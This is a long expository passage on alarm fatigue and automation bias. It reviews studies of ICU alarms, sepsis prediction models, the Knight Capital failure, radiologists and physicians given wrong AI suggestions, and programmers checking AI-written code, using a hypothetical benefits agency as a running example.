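Monitors beside intensive-care beds issue an alarm when a vital sign leaves its set range or the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive-care units with 77 beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

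Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using all the recorded signals. They found 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and does not pump) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that can be fatal) | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 12% |
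| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 3% |

The average does not represent a typical bed, because one patient, whose heart signal was weak in most leads, produced 45% of the judged alarms. It is also misleading for the most dangerous conditions. A nurse who learned from experience that about one alarm in nine is real would badly underestimate the chance that a ventricular fibrillation alarm is real.

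Even a real alarm may not require action. Of the 502 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended every episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines recommend stepping in. All 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients.

Many of the excess alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130, so the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Toothbrushing could look like a deadly rhythm in six of the seven recorded leads while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but bedside screens displayed only two leads.

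Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. To illustrate the consequences, they cite a 2010 death at a prestigious US hospital. Several low-heart-rate alarms preceded the patient's cardiac arrest, but none of the staff on duty recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, they have not established how strong the link is or agreed on how to measure fatigue. Questionnaires have not resolved this. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly greater fatigue than those who worked fewer.

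### A warning for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic released a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers published an evaluation.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 843 of these stays, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Clinicians had already caught many of the 843 cases on their own, and the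 model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score partly reflected what a doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that one measure of the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when the test used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Low acknowledgement may reflect workload as well as distrust. But a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics loses nothing by ignoring the alert.

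Those results describe an old model, although more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

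| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The first version had positive predictive values of only 7% to 14% across the four systems, and the second did better in all of them. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but its alerts were less often right because fewer of its patients had sepsis, as Bayes' rule predicts.

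These figures count each visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. With repeat alerts included, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

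### Ninety-seven unread emails

Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, received a correct warning early enough to act on it, but did nothing. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market and missed the eighth. That server still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

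On the morning of 1 August, the faulty setup began receiving orders for early trading. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff emails that named the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending out orders that the firm had already filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

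The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described these events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its order penalising the firm. According to the order, Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The SEC does not report how often earlier messages had turned out to be harmless, so false alarms may not be the reason staff left these unread. The emails had no threshold or level of urgency, and no particular person was responsible for responding to them.

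Knight also had a screen for monitoring risk, and when the market opened, senior staff saw on it a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account combined trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. The emails named the cause, but staff did not use them for the diagnosis either. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the losses worse.

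### Removing and ranking alerts

Process industries have worked on this problem for longer than hospitals have. During a disturbance at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a trade body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. Under the guide, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. If a single officer received all 585 of the agency's alerts in an eight-hour day, one would arrive every 49 seconds. The claims can wait, but staff still need time to review them.

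Under the US standard ISA-18.2, first issued in 2009, an alarm must indicate a condition that requires a timely response. A plant team reviews its alarms one at a time and records the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has and what happens if nobody acts. If the operator has nothing to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. The team then ranks the remaining alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time available. EEMUA suggests giving only about 5% the highest priority, since operators can't use that label to choose between alarms if most of them have it.

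At the San Francisco hospital, such a review could have led staff to silence the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps, and the alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month. Silencing it would have removed a third of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. A short delay would also have reduced alarms for changes in the heart signal that may indicate a poor blood supply. The medical criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of these alarms lasted a minute or less.

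But removing alarms does not by itself make the rest much more believable. Without the alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, the share of real alarms among those judged would have risen only from 11% to 14%. EEMUA's benchmarks come mainly from industrial experience and operator surveys. They measure how many alarms a person receives, not how many are true, so a plant could meet them by switching off alarms it needs.

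Raising the threshold makes alerts more believable, but it also makes the monitor miss more wrong decisions. Suppose the agency raises its monitor's threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.5%. If the bell curves of signal detection theory describe the monitor well, its sensitivity falls from 90% to about 64%. Each day it would then flag about 64 wrong decisions and 50 correct ones, and the positive predictive value would rise from 15% to 56%. An officer would have good reason to open every alert, but the monitor would miss 36 wrong decisions a day instead of 10.

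### Alerts that state how likely an error is

A monitor usually calculates a score and then reduces it to a yes or a no. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, proposed giving the operator some of the discarded information. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", in place of a single warning. The agency could use its old threshold for the lower level and the stricter one for the higher level:

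| Level | Alerts a day | Real errors among them | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely error | about 113 | 64 | 56% |
| Possible error | about 472 | 26 | 6% |
| All alerts | 585 | 90 | 15% |

The monitor has not changed and still misses only 10 errors. But officers who open the 113 likely errors first will find 64 real ones, compared with about 17 in the same number of alerts chosen at random.

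In Sorkin's experiment, participants tracked a target while judging whether a set of numbers came from a signal or from noise. Graded alerts, in colour or synthetic speech, helped participants divide their attention better and did not necessarily add to the demands on it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms. Participants with graded alarms reported more trust, complied more, and did better on both the alarm task and their other task. The yes-or-no alarms gave participants a reason to check everything, and when they were able to, their other work suffered.

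These results come from short laboratory tasks. In an office, officers may stop opening the 472 possible errors, since 94% of them are false. The agency would then miss 36 errors a day, as if it had raised the threshold, while its reports still showed a sensitivity of 90%. It needs to assign someone to work through the lower level, or at least count the errors there as missed. The levels also have to remain accurate. If the system improves tenfold and the thresholds stay where they are, only about 11% of the alerts labelled "likely error" will be errors.

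### Getting a response, and finding out whether it helps

Staff responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its designers worked closely with nurses and doctors, whose feedback led them to make the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before it alerted anyone. The system also took account of other illnesses that can look like sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, most within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

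An 89% response is far higher than the 13% at the health system that used Epic's model, but the comparison is rough. Entering an evaluation differs from acknowledging an alert, and the hospitals differed in staffing and training. The 38% also comes from clinicians who had just seen a sepsis warning, whereas researchers calculated the figures for Epic's model from fixed criteria in patients' records. Still, an alert that is right more than a third of the time and comes with a clear next step gives staff a better reason to respond.

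*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 590,736 patients whom the system monitored. Of these, 6,877 had sepsis and an alert before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative difference of about 19%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

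Every patient in the comparison had an alert. The two groups differed in how quickly staff responded, and staff do not choose at random which patients get a quick response. Later accounts still often present the result as an effect of the alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes it as rare evidence that such an alert can improve outcomes, and the medical information service epocrates credits the system with "a corresponding 18% reduction in sepsis mortality".

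Mortality could be lower after prompt responses to the alert even if the alert changed nothing. Doctors might recognise typical cases of sepsis early and unusual ones late, with or without the alert. They would then quickly confirm the alerts for typical cases, and those patients would get antibiotics sooner and perhaps survive more often. A well-staffed ward might also both answer alerts faster and give better care in general. The bias could also run the other way, since doctors may hurry most for the sickest patients, which would hide a real benefit. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the severity of illness in the records, but the records do not contain everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The study supports the view that prompt treatment matters, but it does not show how many patients would have been treated promptly without the alert.

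A Korean trial from January 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness, because the staff's own decisions created the groups it compared. Of 2,906 ward patients with a high-risk alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours, and the others were the comparison group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31).

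A fairer test compares wards where staff see the alerts with wards where the same alerts stay hidden. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) did this in SCREEN, a trial of 60,055 admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, which Critical Care Reviews describes in detail. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It ran on every ward from the start, but staff could see it only from a date that the researchers had randomly assigned to their ward.

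| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged an alert | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Blood test for lactate within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Death in hospital within 90 days, all patients | 3.2% | 3.1% |

(The first three rows cover patients who triggered an alert. Some patients in the hidden group moved to wards where staff could see them.)

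Most nurses acknowledged the alerts, but only about one patient in seven had the blood test the alert recommended. An acknowledgement rate therefore measures how often people click on alerts, but it is weak evidence of whether they act on them.

The trial found a lower risk of death with visible alerts only after statistical adjustment. The raw death rates were practically equal, but more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the visible group arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group. After a reasonable adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. Visible alerts were also associated with more emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, more new kidney dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic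 treatment. If these increases are real, responding to more alerts harms some patients as well as taking up staff time.

Other field results from 2025 and 2026 mostly show faster treatment, but the effect on survival is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two randomised studies. In a US emergency department, a sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The message gave a particular person a particular task, which Knight's emails did not. In a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, though the median time fell by only four minutes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026),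 another review, includes one controlled study in which patients with automated sepsis monitoring had lower mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed Korean hospitals that introduced a cardiac-arrest alert at different times. Among patients with sepsis, deaths in hospital fell from 9.82% to 6.66%, but staff did not start critical care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner. An alert that saves lives should do so by changing what staff do, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the fall.

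Hospitals are expanding their use of these alerts before firmer evidence is available. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that it would extend the commercial successor of TREWS, which it already used in 13 hospitals, to its other US hospitals. *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in a pilot with more than 3,330 patients, the clinic had a tenth as many false alerts as with its older tools and identified 46% more cases. Bayes' rule suggests that such a cut in false alerts should restore belief in an alert, though these figures do not show whether more patients survived. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Korea that will introduce an AI alert for cardiac arrest to general wards in stages, much as SCREEN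 did.

The benefits agency could run a similar trial fairly cheaply. The monitor would check claims in all 10 districts, but each month officers in only one more district, chosen at random, would start seeing its alerts. Auditors who did not know which claims the monitor had flagged would check a random sample of final decisions from every district. If districts with visible alerts were no more likely to pay claimants correctly than the others, a high response rate would not justify keeping the alerts.

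## Why do supervisors accept wrong outputs?

Officers may ignore a correct alert after seeing too many false alarms, but they can also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume all is well when the system flags nothing, instead of looking for evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the benefits system misreads a payslip and proposes a refusal, and the officer signs it even though the payslip is in the file. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system flagged nothing, as when the officer overlooks one of the 10 wrong decisions a day that the monitor misses.

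An officer who nearly always agrees with the system does not necessarily have automation bias. The system is right on 99% of claims, so a perfect officer would also agree with it on 99%. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The police officers decided between custody and rehabilitation themselves but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS describes this as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone cannot establish that, because the officers might have reached the same decisions without the tool. Testing for the bias requires cases where the output is wrong and people could have found out, and most researchers create such cases on purpose.

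### Attention goes to other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For the others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

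After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well in both conditions. Since they could see the failures, the likely explanation is that steady automation gave them little reason to check it while they did other work. The constant condition included both low and high reliability, so how predictable the automation is may matter as much as how reliable it is.

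Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes and affects teams as well as individuals. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two terms by type of failure, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

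Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, in earlier experiments, people showed less of it when they had to account for their decisions to others, and more under time pressure or on complex tasks.

The attention account implies that an officer at the benefits agency who sees one error in 1,000 claims has less reason to look closely than one who sees an error in every 100. The improved system makes far fewer mistakes, but the officer may catch a smaller share of them.

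### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

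| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct.

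The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this happens at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the AI system was simulated, that its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of clinical systems, and that no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the table does not separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the help of right ones.

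In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced readers completely from the AI's false marks, though each group was very small.

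These were mostly errors of commission. A study from July 2026 also tested omission, using a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with AI prompts on suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

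However, the readers did better with AI on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. On one normal image, six of the 10 readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but two did so when the AI showed three false prompts. Two of those prompts had scores of 35 out of 100 and the third had 10, so readers may have taken the low scores as evidence that the area was probably harmless.

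In signal detection terms, the readers may have become less willing to call anything cancer unless the AI strongly agreed. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if their attention had barely changed. The small differences in gaze fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a large loss of attention. The study had 10 readers and a test set full of AI errors, so it cannot establish which explanation is correct.

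Despite these errors, AI improved results in ordinary screening. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76). Radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but they found more cancers overall with its help.

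### Doctors advised by a language model

A mark on a mammogram points to a spot that the radiologist can look at again, whereas a language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such advice from ChatGPT-4o in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They set out the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how they ran the trial. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how AI works and where it fails. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

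According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had inserted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. Flawed advice lowered scores even though every physician had the training, but the trial can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group for comparison.

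The researchers wrote the errors themselves and measured how the physicians responded, so the findings don't depend much on the use of ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so physicians using them would meet such errors less often at work.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice about uncertain cases.

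People also fail to use good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain both problems. A radiologist can check a marked region at a glance, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who cannot easily tell good advice from bad will sometimes follow the bad and reject the good. None of these trials tested this explanation directly.

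Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But they did not insert errors, and if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if no one had checked its suggestions.

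### Code that passes its checks

People who supervise AI coding agents, which write and edit software from a short request, have many ways to check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how they use these checks. In preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, people described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or after the AI had done well a few times. Some said they realized they had been checking less only after an obvious failure, such as a citation to a nonexistent article.

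The main experiment had 36 participants who knew at least basic Python programming. Each used an agent to complete six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct. Another had a visible defect, which failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The third had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

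Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high in the failures as in the successes, so a manager who asked these participants how sure they were would have learned very little about whether they had fixed the defect.

Few of them simply accepted the code. In almost every task they did more than run the required checks.

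| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without following these steps.)

The largest loss was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants reran the example they had received, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One task was to add up a gym member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Participants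 fixed that defect in only 1 of 12 attempts, yet average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

Programming skill helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into correcting it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so an employer could not rely on such sensors to tell whether someone is overseeing an agent properly.

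After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may be due to the feedback or to practice.

Overall, a visible failure did not make people more careful with later outputs. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. Among the later defects, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between them.

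Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call the result suggestive, and it does not establish that a single success is enough to make people stop checking. The 24 tasks came from only 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The counts also add up to 13 of 35, which is 37% rather than 40%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. If the effect of a visible failure had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate before any failure in the round. The fall to 9% needs another explanation, and chance is plausible in such a small group. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, although the difference in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

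Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were defective, and some participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to justify much effort. Professional developers have more at stake, but they also encounter defects less often, so they have less reason to look for them.

### Hotline staff with a faulty score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records, such as past welfare contacts and criminal history, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted an especially high risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

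The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some records with zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because no ethics board would allow researchers to show false risk scores in real child-abuse cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. They excluded cases in which staff had no choice or saw no score, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

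The staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But staff did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others, and so avoided many errors of omission. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range.

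Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. That difference is real, but most families with a mistaken label still faced an investigation. Outside the highest range of scores, staff showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. They may reasonably have preferred to err in this direction, because an unnecessary investigation is distressing for a family but missing a child in danger is worse.

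The study has other limits. It treats the recalculated score as correct, though that score is also only a prediction, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Staff could also have produced these results without noticing any error, if they heard something worrying on the phone and gave it more weight than the score. They seem to have corrected many individual decisions without discovering that the tool was broken, which would have required someone to compare scores with records across many cases.

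### What the hotline staff had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions at the hotline, but they suggest several reasons for the result. Staff still had the call and the original records, including the correct values that the tool had read as zeros, and they had time to look at them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could overrule it, though some cases required a supervisor's approval.

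Neither the freedom to overrule nor access to the evidence is a sufficient explanation. The radiologists, physicians and programmers were also free to overrule. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, and the programmers had both the code and the requirements.

| People | Main evidence besides the output | What the evidence required of them |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment | The image that the AI had supposedly rated | Rate an ambiguous image differently from the AI |
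| Programmers | The code, the requirements and any test they thought to run | Work out what might be wrong and design a test for it |
| Hotline staff | A phone call that the tool did not use, and the original records | Listen to the call and read the file |

The most striking difference is where the evidence came from. Hotline staff heard about a bruised, frightened child directly from the caller, so a fault in the tool could not alter the description. They also had to take the call anyway, so they got this evidence without first having to suspect an error. The programmers had to think of a way the code might be wrong before they could produce any useful evidence. This explanation fits all three cases, but the studies differ in too many other respects to prove it. For example, the hotline staff were predicting a family's future, and people may defer less to a machine's prediction than to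 its reading of an image.

Freedom to overrule the system probably matters, even if it is not enough. The EDPS says that people may hesitate to reject an output because they fear the consequences if the system was right, or because they feel less expert than it. A benefits officer who overrules a correct refusal has made a visible mistake, while one who accepts a wrong refusal can say that the system recommended it. If the agency records only mistaken overrides, officers have a good reason to accept the system's refusals.

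In the benefits agency, an officer who reads only the system's summary of a claim is no more able than the system to catch a misread payslip. The payslip itself is better evidence, and a call to the employer is better still, but the officer has to seek these out, whereas the phone call at the hotline comes in unprompted.

Training is the advantage most likely to disappear over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who join the hotline after the tool is introduced will be as good at questioning it. Sánchez reviews a Polish study that gives some reason for concern. After four endoscopy centres introduced AI that detects polyps, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. But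 the doctors had learned their skill without AI, which future hotline staff and benefits officers may never have to do.

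## How many decisions can one person review?

Officers at the benefits agency may not have time to look up the records behind a score, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. Reviewing the 585 flagged claims at three minutes each takes about 29 hours of staff time a day. Three minutes is enough to open a file and compare the payslip with the proposed decision, but not to phone an employer. A fuller check of 10 minutes per claim would bring the total to 97.5 hours. Reading all 10,000 claims would take 500 hours even at three minutes each.

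Nobody can review claims all day without a pause, so 29 hours of reviewing is too much for four officers on eight-hour shifts. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, an officer has 5.6 hours a day for reviewing, so the agency needs five or six officers. A single officer could review 112 claims a day at three minutes each, almost exactly the number the graded monitor labels "likely error".

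### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which one person directs several robots. They call the number of robots that a person can control at once the *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell give the usual version:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

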